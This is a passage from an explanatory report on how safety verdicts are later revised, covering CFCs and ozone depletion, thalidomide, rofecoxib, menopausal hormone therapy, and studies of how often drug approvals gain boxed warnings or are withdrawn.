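Together the two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start the cycle again, so it acts as a catalyst. By common estimates, one chlorine atom can destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules before other reactions carry it back to the lower atmosphere. CFCs can therefore do serious damage even though they make up less than a billionth of the air.

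CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they are so unreactive, and for the same reason they last long enough to reach the ozone layer. A more reactive gas would have been more dangerous to the household but would have broken down before it got that high.

### Lovelock's detector and the 1974 prediction

Nobody could measure tiny traces of CFCs until James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, invented the electron capture detector. Its radioactive source emits electrons, which produce a steady current. When CFC molecules capture some of the electrons, the current drops. Combined with gas chromatography, which separates a sample into its components, the detector could find CFCs at one part in a trillion.

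A British funding panel rejected Lovelock's proposal to measure CFCs over the ocean because it thought the measurement impossible, but in 1971 he took his electron capture detector on a voyage towards Antarctica. He found CFCs all the way south, far from the northern countries that made and used them, and concluded that they were accumulating because nothing in the lower atmosphere removed them. He was interested in CFCs as tracers of air movement, but he added in his 1973 paper that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard". This was in effect a second safety verdict, and it lasted about a year.

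The industry had also started to wonder where its CFCs went. In 1972 DuPont, the chemical company, invited other manufacturers to discuss the ecology of CFCs and related compounds. In the invitation, quoted in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), DuPont estimated releases at nearly a billion pounds a year and said it would be prudent to investigate effects on plants and animals. This question was broader than the one asked in 1930, but it still left out the ozone layer. Nineteen companies formed a research panel, which eventually spent at least $20 million.

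Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, read Lovelock's results and asked what eventually happened to the gas. He gave the problem to Mario Molina, who had joined his group in the autumn of 1973. They had an answer in about four months, using only measurements that other scientists had already published. In their *Nature* paper (1974), they estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years and that concentrations would reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time.

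A simple model shows why they expected such a rise. If M is the amount of CFCs in the air, E the yearly emissions and τ the average lifetime, then M changes at a rate of E − M/τ and levels off at E × τ. Emissions of 800,000 tonnes a year would build up to 32 million tonnes with a lifetime of 40 years and to 120 million with a lifetime of 150. The model also implies a slow recovery, since with a lifetime of 100 years, 37% of the gas would remain a century after all emissions stopped.

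Later in 1974 Rowland and Molina predicted that if CFC production stayed constant, it would eventually destroy 7 to 13% of the world's ozone. At a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, they warned that a 10% loss could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

It is hard to blame the testers of 1930 for missing this. Sydney Chapman published the basic theory of how ozone forms and decays that year, and nobody could detect CFCs in ordinary air for decades afterwards. The oversight was harder to excuse by 1971. By then Paul Crutzen had argued that nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone catalytically, and other scientists had warned that supersonic aircraft exhaust would do so. Anyone who then wondered about CFCs could have worked out the danger from the scientific literature, as Molina soon did.

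### Industry's reply and the first bans

Manufacturers objected that the prediction was only a calculation. That was true in 1974, when nobody had yet found the chlorine compounds it required in the stratosphere. DuPont promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded petrol fifty years earlier, and both promises left critics to prove harm while sales continued.

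Andersen and colleagues, who worked on the later treaty and have little sympathy for the industry's campaign, say it included personal attacks and efforts to blacklist scientists. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* reportedly suggested that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents.

Even so, evidence for the theory accumulated quickly. A US government programme on high-altitude aircraft concluded in 1975 that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone six times as efficiently as nitrogen oxides from the planes. In 1976, instruments on balloons detected chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere, a compound that forms when chlorine reacts with ozone.

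Oregon passed a ban on CFC sprays in 1975. In 1978 three US federal agencies banned all non-essential uses of CFCs in food, drug and cosmetic products. By then most American companies had switched, after SC Johnson and other firms began to advertise sprays without CFCs. The alternatives were also cheaper. Canada and Sweden enacted bans too, but most of Europe did not, and CFCs were still used for refrigeration everywhere.

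The first contrary evidence thus appeared 44 years after 1930. Reversal took 48 years, counting to the federal ban, or 45 if Oregon's law counts. But federal regulators acted within four years of the first evidence, surely helped by cheap substitutes for what was a luxury product.

### The shrinking estimates and the ozone hole

Over the next decade the predicted ozone loss kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual global loss, with emissions held constant, at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. Most of the changes came from laboratory measurements of reaction rates. In 1977, for example, chemists found that one reaction involving nitric oxide was much faster than they had assumed, which raised the forecast.

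Ozone over Antarctica had already been falling steeply for several springs when the 1984 report gave officials reasonable grounds to think the problem was shrinking. In 1981 instruments at Japanese, British and other research stations there recorded a drop of about 20%, but according to Andersen and colleagues, none of the scientists published that year's results or checked them with other stations. Japanese researchers reported low values in 1984 without recognising their importance.

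Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published the decisive paper in May 1985. At their Halley Bay station, average October ozone had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200. (A hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.) They blamed CFCs, but had so far shown only that ozone fell while chlorine rose, not that one caused the other.

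The models had missed the hole because they contained only reactions between gases. In those models, most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere sat in two compounds that leave ozone alone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). The Antarctic winter changes this in several steps:

1. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica. The air becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere.
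2. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the two harmless compounds react with each other: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃.
3. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms, which attack ozone and form ClO.
4. Free oxygen atoms are too scarce there for the ordinary cycle to run fast. Instead, two ClO molecules combine, and sunlight breaks up the product and frees both chlorine atoms to attack again.

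The forecasts had changed repeatedly, but none had predicted the ozone hole. Better values for the known reactions could have narrowed the forecast range of 2 to 16.5%, but the models would still have left out a reaction on ice. The forecasts also gave global averages over many decades, whereas the hole was a local loss of about a third that returned every spring.

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had also been recording the hole. The agency's software flagged values below 180 Dobson units as probable errors, because scientists had not thought such low values possible. This delayed the discovery, but the software kept the readings, contrary to a popular story that it threw them away. In 1984 NASA scientists noticed a cluster of flagged readings over Antarctica from the previous October. They compared them with data from the ground instrument at the South Pole, which wrongly showed about 300 units,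 and so had reason to distrust the satellite. They were preparing to present the satellite data at a conference in August 1985 when Farman's paper appeared. The satellite maps then showed that the loss covered an area the size of a continent.

### The Montreal Protocol and the phase-out

In March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research, under a convention that mentioned CFCs only in an annex. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century.

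Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before anyone had established the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. NASA research aircraft were still flying into the hole from southern Chile that month. Their measurements showed that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide was highest, and NASA announced the results two weeks after the signing. The hole probably made agreement easier, but the formal case for the treaty rested on the older prediction that CFCs would deplete ozone worldwide. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, nearly thirteen years after promising to do so if they were shown to be harmful.

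Cost was less of an obstacle than industry had claimed. In 1987, a team of experts convened by the EPA estimated that alternative chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for under $2 a kilogram. The team also estimated that recovering and recycling old refrigerant would cost less than using the alternatives.

The parties tightened the treaty repeatedly. In 1992 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 1996, with a few exemptions. Developing countries had until 2010. These deadlines put the end of most production 66 to 80 years after the verdict. Use has lasted longer, since old refrigerators and insulating foam still contain CFCs. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

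### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The ozone layer is still recovering because CFCs last so long. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), an international review hosted by the US agency NOAA, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the near-global average. The full 2026 report is due at the end of this year and may revise those dates. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole.

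The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 9.6 million square miles, and NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. NOAA estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels. To separate recovery from weather, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, looked for the pattern across altitudes and months that falling chlorine should produce, and found it.

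The treaty contains a safety verdict that now looks doubtful. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that more is escaping. Together with debris from spacecraft, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

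### The substitutes

Industry first replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These contain hydrogen, so most of the gas breaks down in the lower atmosphere, but some of their chlorine still reaches the ozone layer. The parties brought HCFCs under the treaty in 1992, five years after the first controls on CFCs. In 2007 they agreed to phase them out faster, largely because HCFCs also warm the climate. Few people had thought of HCFCs as more than a temporary improvement, so restricting them was less of a reversal than banning CFCs.

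Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which came next, contain no chlorine and have only a minor effect on ozone, so the judgment that they spare the ozone layer has largely held. But some are powerful greenhouse gases, and the treaty's Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires countries to phase them down, so HFCs, like CFCs, were restricted for a harm other than the one they were chosen to avoid.

This time, the warning came well before companies adopted the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Veerabhadran Ramanathan had shown in 1975 that CFCs, which are chemically related to HFCs, trap heat. HFCs were still an improvement, because CFCs damage both the ozone layer and the climate. Makers of asbestos products faced a similar choice when they replaced one hazardous fibre with another.

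Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15% of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances switched to fluorinated chemicals, which are close chemical relatives. The rest changed to a different technology, contained the gas better or did without the product. In July 2026 the parties were still completing the phase-out of HCFCs while cutting HFCs, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

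## Thalidomide, rofecoxib and hormone therapy

Harm from a medicine should be easier to trace than harm from petrol fumes or a refrigerant, because doctors know who takes the drug and at what dose. It is also easier to trace when the harm is rare among people who do not take the drug. The sedative thalidomide caused deformities that most doctors had never seen, and a few observant clinicians got it withdrawn. The painkiller rofecoxib caused heart attacks, which many older patients have anyway, so it took randomised trials to establish that the drug was responsible. Menopausal hormone therapy went through two reversals. A large trial overturned the belief that it protected the heart, and the US regulator has since removed part of the warning that followed.

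### What supported the sale of thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in November 1957 under the name Contergan. Its main attraction was that an overdose seemed almost impossible. Doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did not kill mice, whereas phenobarbitone, an established sedative, killed half of them at 300 milligrams per kilogram.

Grünenthal's researchers took the survival of mice given thalidomide as a sign of extremely low toxicity, but they never measured how much of the drug reached the animals' blood. According to Botting's *The History of Thalidomide* (2002), the mice survived because they had absorbed very little of it. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British licensee, Distillers, suspected this and later found that finely ground thalidomide in sugar solution was highly toxic to mice. Grünenthal had just begun to sell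 a preparation of that kind as safe for children.

The human evidence was also thin. The first clinical report covered 300 patients, had no placebo group and did not state how long the treatment lasted. Nobody had given thalidomide to pregnant animals. Doctors nevertheless prescribed it widely for morning sickness, and companies sold it in 46 countries (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*).

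### The case reports of 1961

The first sign of trouble with thalidomide was nerve damage. In October 1959 a German neurologist, R. Voss, asked Grünenthal whether the drug could harm the nerves. The company replied that it knew of no such side effects, although doctors and pharmacists had been reporting tingling and cold limbs since April of that year. Voss described three cases at a congress in April 1960, and by the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases.

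Meanwhile, German doctors were seeing babies with phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. A Munich gynaecologist who described one case in 1959 could find no other in records going back to 1913 at a Bavarian institution for disabled children. By August 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz estimated that severe defects of the long bones had become ten times as common in Hamburg.

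William McBride, an obstetrician at a Sydney hospital that delivered 4,000 babies a year, had never seen phocomelia there before May 1961. Three babies were then born with it within five weeks, and thalidomide was the only drug in their mothers' notes. The hospital stopped using it on 13 June. McBride told Distillers' Australian representatives, but the company did not receive their report until 21 November. He also asked a professor of pharmacology to test the drug on animals, but the professor thought the evidence too weak to justify the expense.

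A factual error delayed the discovery in Germany. In August 1961 another paediatrician, Weicker, found thalidomide use recorded in five of 20 case histories. He dismissed a link because he had heard, wrongly, that Americans used the drug widely and had seen no similar birth defects. Lenz suspected the drug in November, and when Weicker went back to his records he found 34 mothers who had taken it. Lenz wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November, and the companies withdrew thalidomide from the German and British markets that month.

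Case reports could carry this much weight because phocomelia was so rare. McBride reported in a letter in *The Lancet* in December that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug in pregnancy had severe malformations. Normally about 1.5% of babies have any congenital abnormality. Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, still had doubts in April 1962. Some mothers who had taken thalidomide had healthy children, and Kim and Scialli (2011), in *Thalidomide*, add that experiments on rats had not reproduced the deformities. Timing explained the healthy births, because the drug causes damage only between about days 20 and 36 after fertilisation. For Warkany, the real proof was that the epidemic ended after the drug was withdrawn. By then more than 10,000 affected children had been born.

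The first contrary evidence came two and a half years after the German launch, if Voss's congress talk counts. British packs carried a warning about nerve damage from September 1960, just under three years after the launch, and use in the main markets ended after four years. The decisive evidence, on birth defects, appeared in a journal only after the withdrawal.

### Why the United States had not approved it

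In September 1960, the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. At that time a manufacturer could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, found deficiencies in every part of it and in several resubmissions.

In February 1961 the FDA learned about the nerve damage. Kelsey complained in a letter that Merrell had known of the British evidence and had not "forthrightly disclosed" it, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. She then asked for proof that thalidomide would not harm a fetus, because Merrell proposed it for insomnia in pregnancy. Merrell had no such proof and offered a warning label instead. The application was still pending when news of the birth defects arrived from Europe.

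Kelsey had refused to take missing evidence as a sign that the drug was safe, though she had not foreseen phocomelia. Her refusal did not protect everyone, because Merrell had already given samples to about 1,200 American doctors. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) links 17 births of deformed infants to the drug.

The scandal revived a Senate bill originally aimed at drug prices and misleading advertising. The resulting law, signed in October 1962, barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA had approved it, and gave the agency 180 days to decide. It also required manufacturers to prove in adequate and well-controlled studies that their drugs worked, and to report serious side effects after approval. Britain had no independent body checking new medicines until it set up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs in 1963. The committee's minimum standards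 included tests on pregnant rabbits and on pregnant mice or rats.

### Whether earlier tests would have found the danger

Somers gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits after the withdrawal and reported in April 1962 that their young had shortened front legs. The experiment took about five months. Botting concludes that insufficient animal testing caused the disaster, and rejects the makers' defence that nobody tested drugs on pregnant animals in the 1950s. Several years before Somers's experiment, scientists had given rats another sedative, meprobamate, bred them and examined the offspring.

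Vargesson is less sure that anyone could have prevented the disaster, partly because mice are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits. Rats given the drug reabsorb damaged embryos more often than they give birth to deformed young, so a breeding test like the one for meprobamate might have shown only smaller litters. A test on rabbits would very likely have revealed the danger before launch, but few companies at the time would have thought to run one.

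### The return of thalidomide

In July 1998 the FDA (1998) approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy. In controlled trials, skin lesions had improved in 70 to 80% of patients on thalidomide, compared with about 25% of those on placebo. Only registered doctors could prescribe it, for a month at a time. Women needed a negative pregnancy test within 24 hours of starting treatment and had to use two forms of contraception. In 2006 the FDA also approved it for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A restriction programme was still in force in April 2026.

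The approval did not contradict the 1961 finding. Regulators still consider the drug dangerous in pregnancy, and they cleared it for other patients under conditions meant to keep it away from pregnant women. Such conditions can fail, as in Brazil, where some leprosy patients shared their tablets and more children have been born with the same malformations.

### Rofecoxib and the VIGOR trial

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can cause ulcers and bleeding because that enzyme helps protect the stomach lining. Merck designed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to block COX-2 alone. The FDA approved it in May 1999.

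Merck's VIGOR trial tested whether rofecoxib caused less stomach damage than naproxen, comparing daily doses of 50 milligrams of rofecoxib and 1,000 milligrams of naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of rofecoxib's drug class, rofecoxib roughly halved the number of serious stomach and gut injuries. But 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib (about 20 people) had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen (about 4). The FDA had these results by June 2000.

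VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The investigators favoured the second explanation because naproxen, like aspirin, reduces production of thromboxane, which promotes clotting. But rofecoxib could also plausibly have caused harm, since early research suggested that drugs like it lower prostacyclin, which opposes clotting, and leave thromboxane unchanged.

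It was hard to believe that naproxen explained the whole difference, because it would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But so few heart attacks occurred that the true difference might have been much smaller. In April 2002, nearly two years after it received the data, the FDA added a warning about heart attacks and strokes to rofecoxib's label.

### The trial that ended sales

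The APPROVe trial was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented colon polyps. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), its final analysis, describes a randomised, double-blind comparison of 25 milligrams a day with placebo over three years. Because the comparison was with placebo, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain any difference in cardiovascular events between the groups.

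*A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that in a trial of 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had events caused by blood clots. The rates were 1.5 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years (one patient-year is one person followed for a year), a relative risk of 1.92. The investigators stopped the trial about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

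At the rates seen in APPROVe, an ordinary approval trial would have missed the problem. A trial with 500 patients in each group and six months of treatment gives 250 patient-years per group, so the expected count is about four events on rofecoxib and two on placebo. A difference that small could easily arise by chance.

The first reports of APPROVe stated that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months. The journal withdrew that statement in 2006, after the investigators corrected an error in their statistical test. British medical records also suggest an earlier effect. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) found a raised risk among patients who had taken the drug continuously for three to six months.

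The same researchers suggest that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They get this figure by multiplying APPROVe's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients by 80 million users. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes every user took the drug for as long as the trial's patients did, and many people take painkillers for only a few weeks.

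### Whether earlier data would have sufficed

Peter Jüni and colleagues published a pooled analysis of the randomised trials of rofecoxib in *The Lancet* in December 2004. They calculated that the trials completed by the end of 2000 already showed a statistically significant increase in heart attacks, with a relative risk of 2.3. The risk did not clearly depend on whether the comparison was with naproxen, another painkiller or placebo. By their analysis, Merck could have recognised the danger almost four years before it withdrew the drug.

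Merck had published its own pooled analysis in 2001 and found no excess risk compared with placebo. That analysis used a different set of trials and counted strokes and vascular deaths along with heart attacks. The disagreement makes it harder to argue that the evidence was conclusive by 2001, but the evidence was probably strong enough to justify adding a prominent warning and running a trial designed to measure heart risk, neither of which Merck did at the time.

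Moslemzadeh and colleagues asked whether routine records could have settled the matter sooner. They identified 3,218 British rofecoxib users who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. Comparing each patient's use of the drug just before the event with their earlier use gave a significant result with two years of data. A comparison of these patients with 10,745 similar users needed three years of data.

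The records would not have given an earlier warning than VIGOR, because two years after launch was May 2001. They might have helped to answer the argument about naproxen, because they did not compare rofecoxib with it. But the researchers already knew which harm to look for. The faster method can also exaggerate a risk when use of a drug is growing, because patients are then more likely to be taking it in the later period whether or not it harms them.

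The time to first contrary evidence was about a year and a half, counting to VIGOR's publication in November 2000. The time to reversal was just under three years, and the time to end of use was a little over five. VIGOR was already enrolling patients when the FDA approved the drug, so delaying approval by about a year would have supplied the first signal beforehand. Decisive evidence like APPROVe's would have required a placebo-controlled trial of several years, which was feasible, but regulators did not ask for it. Few withdrawals rest on such strong evidence. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) found that case reports were the basis for 83% of withdrawals linked to deaths.

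### The belief that hormones protect the heart

Doctors have prescribed oestrogen for hot flushes and other menopausal symptoms since the 1940s. Women who still have a womb usually take it with a second hormone, a progestogen, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb lining. By the 1980s many doctors believed that oestrogen prevented heart disease, which becomes more common after menopause.

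The belief that hormone therapy prevented coronary disease rested largely on observational studies, in which researchers follow people who have chosen their own treatment. In 1991 the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed 48,470 American women for up to ten years, reported that current users of oestrogen had 44% less major coronary disease than women who had never used it. The American College of Physicians advised in 1992 that women at increased risk of coronary disease were likely to benefit from hormone therapy. The FDA never approved the therapy for preventing coronary disease, so the safety verdict came from an expert body.

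Women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and wealthier than those who did not, and researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured. Many users had also been taking hormones for years before the studies began, so the studies could miss women who had a heart attack soon after starting. In 1998 a randomised trial of 2,763 women with heart disease found that hormones had no overall benefit and that women taking them had more heart attacks and coronary deaths in the first year of treatment.

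### The Women's Health Initiative

The US National Institutes of Health began the Women's Health Initiative in the early 1990s. One of its trials assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a daily pill of oestrogen and progestogen or to placebo. The investigators stopped it in July 2002, after an average follow-up of 5.2 years, because the increase in breast cancer had passed a preset safety limit and the overall harms exceeded the benefits.

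| Outcome | Hormones, cases per 10,000 women a year | Placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | 1.29 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | 1.41 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 | 2.13 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | 1.26 |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 | 0.63 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | 0.66 |

A hazard ratio of 1.29 means the rate of coronary disease was 29% higher among women taking hormones. The extra risk to any one woman was small, at seven more cases per 10,000 women a year, and the two groups had similar death rates. But healthy women might take hormones for decades to prevent heart disease, and even a small increase in the disease defeated that purpose.

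In January 2003 the FDA announced a boxed warning about heart disease, stroke and breast cancer, and later added dementia. The warning covered oestrogen products in general, including skin patches and low-dose vaginal creams, which the trial had not tested.

The first contrary evidence came six years after the 1992 advice, and the reversal came after about ten. The drugs remained available for menopausal symptoms, so their use never ended. Researchers could have obtained the decisive evidence before anyone recommended hormones for the heart, since oestrogen had been on sale for half a century. But getting it required a trial of thousands of healthy women over several years, which began only after the advice appeared.

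### The second reversal

The women in the trial were 63 on average, more than a decade older than most women who start hormones for hot flushes. In 2007 the investigators re-analysed this trial together with a companion trial of oestrogen alone. The hazard ratio for coronary disease was 0.76 among women who had started within ten years of menopause, 1.10 among those who started 10 to 19 years after menopause, and 1.28 among those who started later. The trend was statistically significant, but the apparent benefit in the first group could have been due to chance. The finding on dementia came only from women aged 65 and over.

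The FDA announced its cuts to the boxed warning in November 2025. It approved new labels for six products in February 2026 and for three patches in October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). By then 29 companies had proposed label changes. Warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the revised labels.

The agency again did not convene an advisory committee for the October changes, and officials told reporters they could provide the supporting evidence later. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, warned that broad changes could make potential harms harder to see, especially for women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers.

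If the 2003 warning counts as a separate verdict, the first contrary evidence came within about four years and the reversal took almost 23. The warning does not meet Hansen and Tickner's test for a false alarm, because the trial's findings on strokes and on breast cancer with the combined pill still stand. The FDA's mistake was to extend results from one pill, in women who were mostly over 60, to other products and to women around 50. Correcting that mistake is difficult because much of the evidence that patches carry a lower risk of blood clots than pills is observational, like the studies that once seemed to show that hormones protected the heart.

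## How often drug approvals are later revised

Researchers can measure how often safety verdicts on medicines are revised because regulators publish lists of the drugs they approve and announce most later warnings and withdrawals. A study can start from every approval in a period and follow each drug forward. Thalidomide, rofecoxib and hormone therapy can't be used to estimate how often safety verdicts fail, since they are well known because their verdicts failed. Estimates range from less than 1% to more than 90%, depending mainly on what the researchers count as a revision.

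### What an approval claims

Regulators approve a medicine when they judge that its benefits outweigh its harms for a stated use, even if they don't yet know all the harms. The FDA has traditionally expected at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, but *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes growing use of faster routes that often accept fewer and shorter trials and leave more of the evidence to be gathered after approval.

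*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken a medicine before its approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. These counts include healthy volunteers and people who took only one dose.

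If a side effect affects a share p of patients, the chance of seeing no case among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires about 3/p patients. In a group of 1,787 people, that means a side effect that affects about one patient in 600, and in a group of 333, about one in 110. Even then, doctors who see a single case may not suspect the drug, especially if the side effect is a common illness.

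Long-term use gets much less testing. For drugs that treat non-life-threatening diseases over the long term, a 1994 international guideline recommends testing at least 1,000 patients in total, including 300 treated for six months and 100 for a year. It gives no reasons for these numbers. By the same arithmetic, 100 patients would reliably reveal only harms that affect about one in 33 or more during the first year.

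Of the 154 ordinary medicines for chronic use that Bouwman and colleagues examined, 73% met the guideline's one-year recommendation and 54% met its six-month one. The six-month share may be higher, because 57 of the assessment reports gave no six-month figure. Only seven of 101 orphan medicines for chronic use met the one-year recommendation, although some of these medicines treat life-threatening diseases, which the guideline does not cover. The median number of people studied fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally under 900 since 2017.

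*Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 cancer trials that reported severe side effects around the time of approval and again after following the same patients for longer. The odds of a severe side effect on the new treatment, relative to the control treatment, were about 10% higher in the later data and rose in 78 of 103 comparisons. The size of the shift is uncertain because another 230 eligible trials had no published update, and because the increase was not significant for side effects that investigators attributed to the treatment.

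### Following every approval forward

*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) covers all 548 new chemical entities that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. The researchers searched 26 yearly editions of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a compendium of drug labels, for newly added boxed warnings. By 2000, 45 drugs had acquired at least one such warning and 16 had left the market for safety reasons. Five drugs are in both groups, so the total is 56, or 10.2%.

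That share understates the long-run risk, because many of the drugs had been on sale for only a few years. The researchers therefore also used the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the chance S(t) that a drug remains unrevised t years after approval:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Each bracket represents a time when revisions occurred. In it, d is the number of drugs revised at that time, and n is the number still unrevised and under observation just before. A drug whose follow-up ends drops out of later values of n but does not count as a success or a failure.

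The hundred invented products from the first section show the effect. Regulators had reversed 12 of them, or 12%. Four of the reversals came in the first four years, so S(4) = 0.96. The newer products then drop out, leaving 48 older ones. Regulators reversed eight of these by year 20, so S(20) = 0.96 × 40/48 = 0.80. The estimated chance of reversal within twenty years is therefore 20%, the same as the share reversed in the older group.

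Lasser and colleagues estimated that a new drug has a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years, and a 4% chance of being withdrawn. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of approval. The FDA replied that the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002). The later part of the 25-year estimate is fragile because only the oldest drugs had been on sale that long. A single late warning, such as the one for liver damage that the stimulant pemoline received after 22.9 years, can shift the result considerably.

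Several of the 56 revisions also reflected the same discovery. Six ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, acquired a boxed warning about pregnancy in the same 1993 edition. The time from approval to warning was 11.7 years for captopril, the oldest, and 1.5 years for benazepril, the newest, because the whole class received the warning at once. Related labels sometimes changed at different times. The label for the antifungal ketoconazole had a boxed warning about a dangerous interaction with the antihistamine terfenadine a year before terfenadine's own label did.

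A follow-up by Lasser and others covered 748 drugs approved from 1975 to 2009. The Hospitalist reports that 15.2% received boxed warnings and 4.3% left the market for safety reasons. Half of the boxed warnings appeared only after a drug had been on the market for 12 years. In the first study, half of the changes, including withdrawals, came within seven years. The measures differ slightly, but longer observation probably explains much of the increase, since it gives late warnings time to appear.

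Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) used a broader definition, counting safety communications (the FDA's public notices about a drug's risks) as well as withdrawals and new or strengthened boxed warnings. According to their abstract, reproduced in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, they followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. The FDA took 123 actions affecting 71 of the drugs, or 32%. Three were withdrawals, 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications. The researchers estimated that 30.8% of drugs had a first action within ten years. Among drugs with at least one action, the median time to the first was 4.2 years.

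In Canada, 22 of 528 approved drugs (4.2%) had been withdrawn, after a median of 1,271 days, or about three and a half years. Lexchin compares this share with 5.5% for drugs that the European regulator approved between 1999 and 2009. Withdrawal rates in the three systems are thus of the same order. Lexchin had earlier found that just under a quarter of new drugs in Canada eventually received a serious safety warning or were withdrawn.

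### From less than 1% to more than 90%

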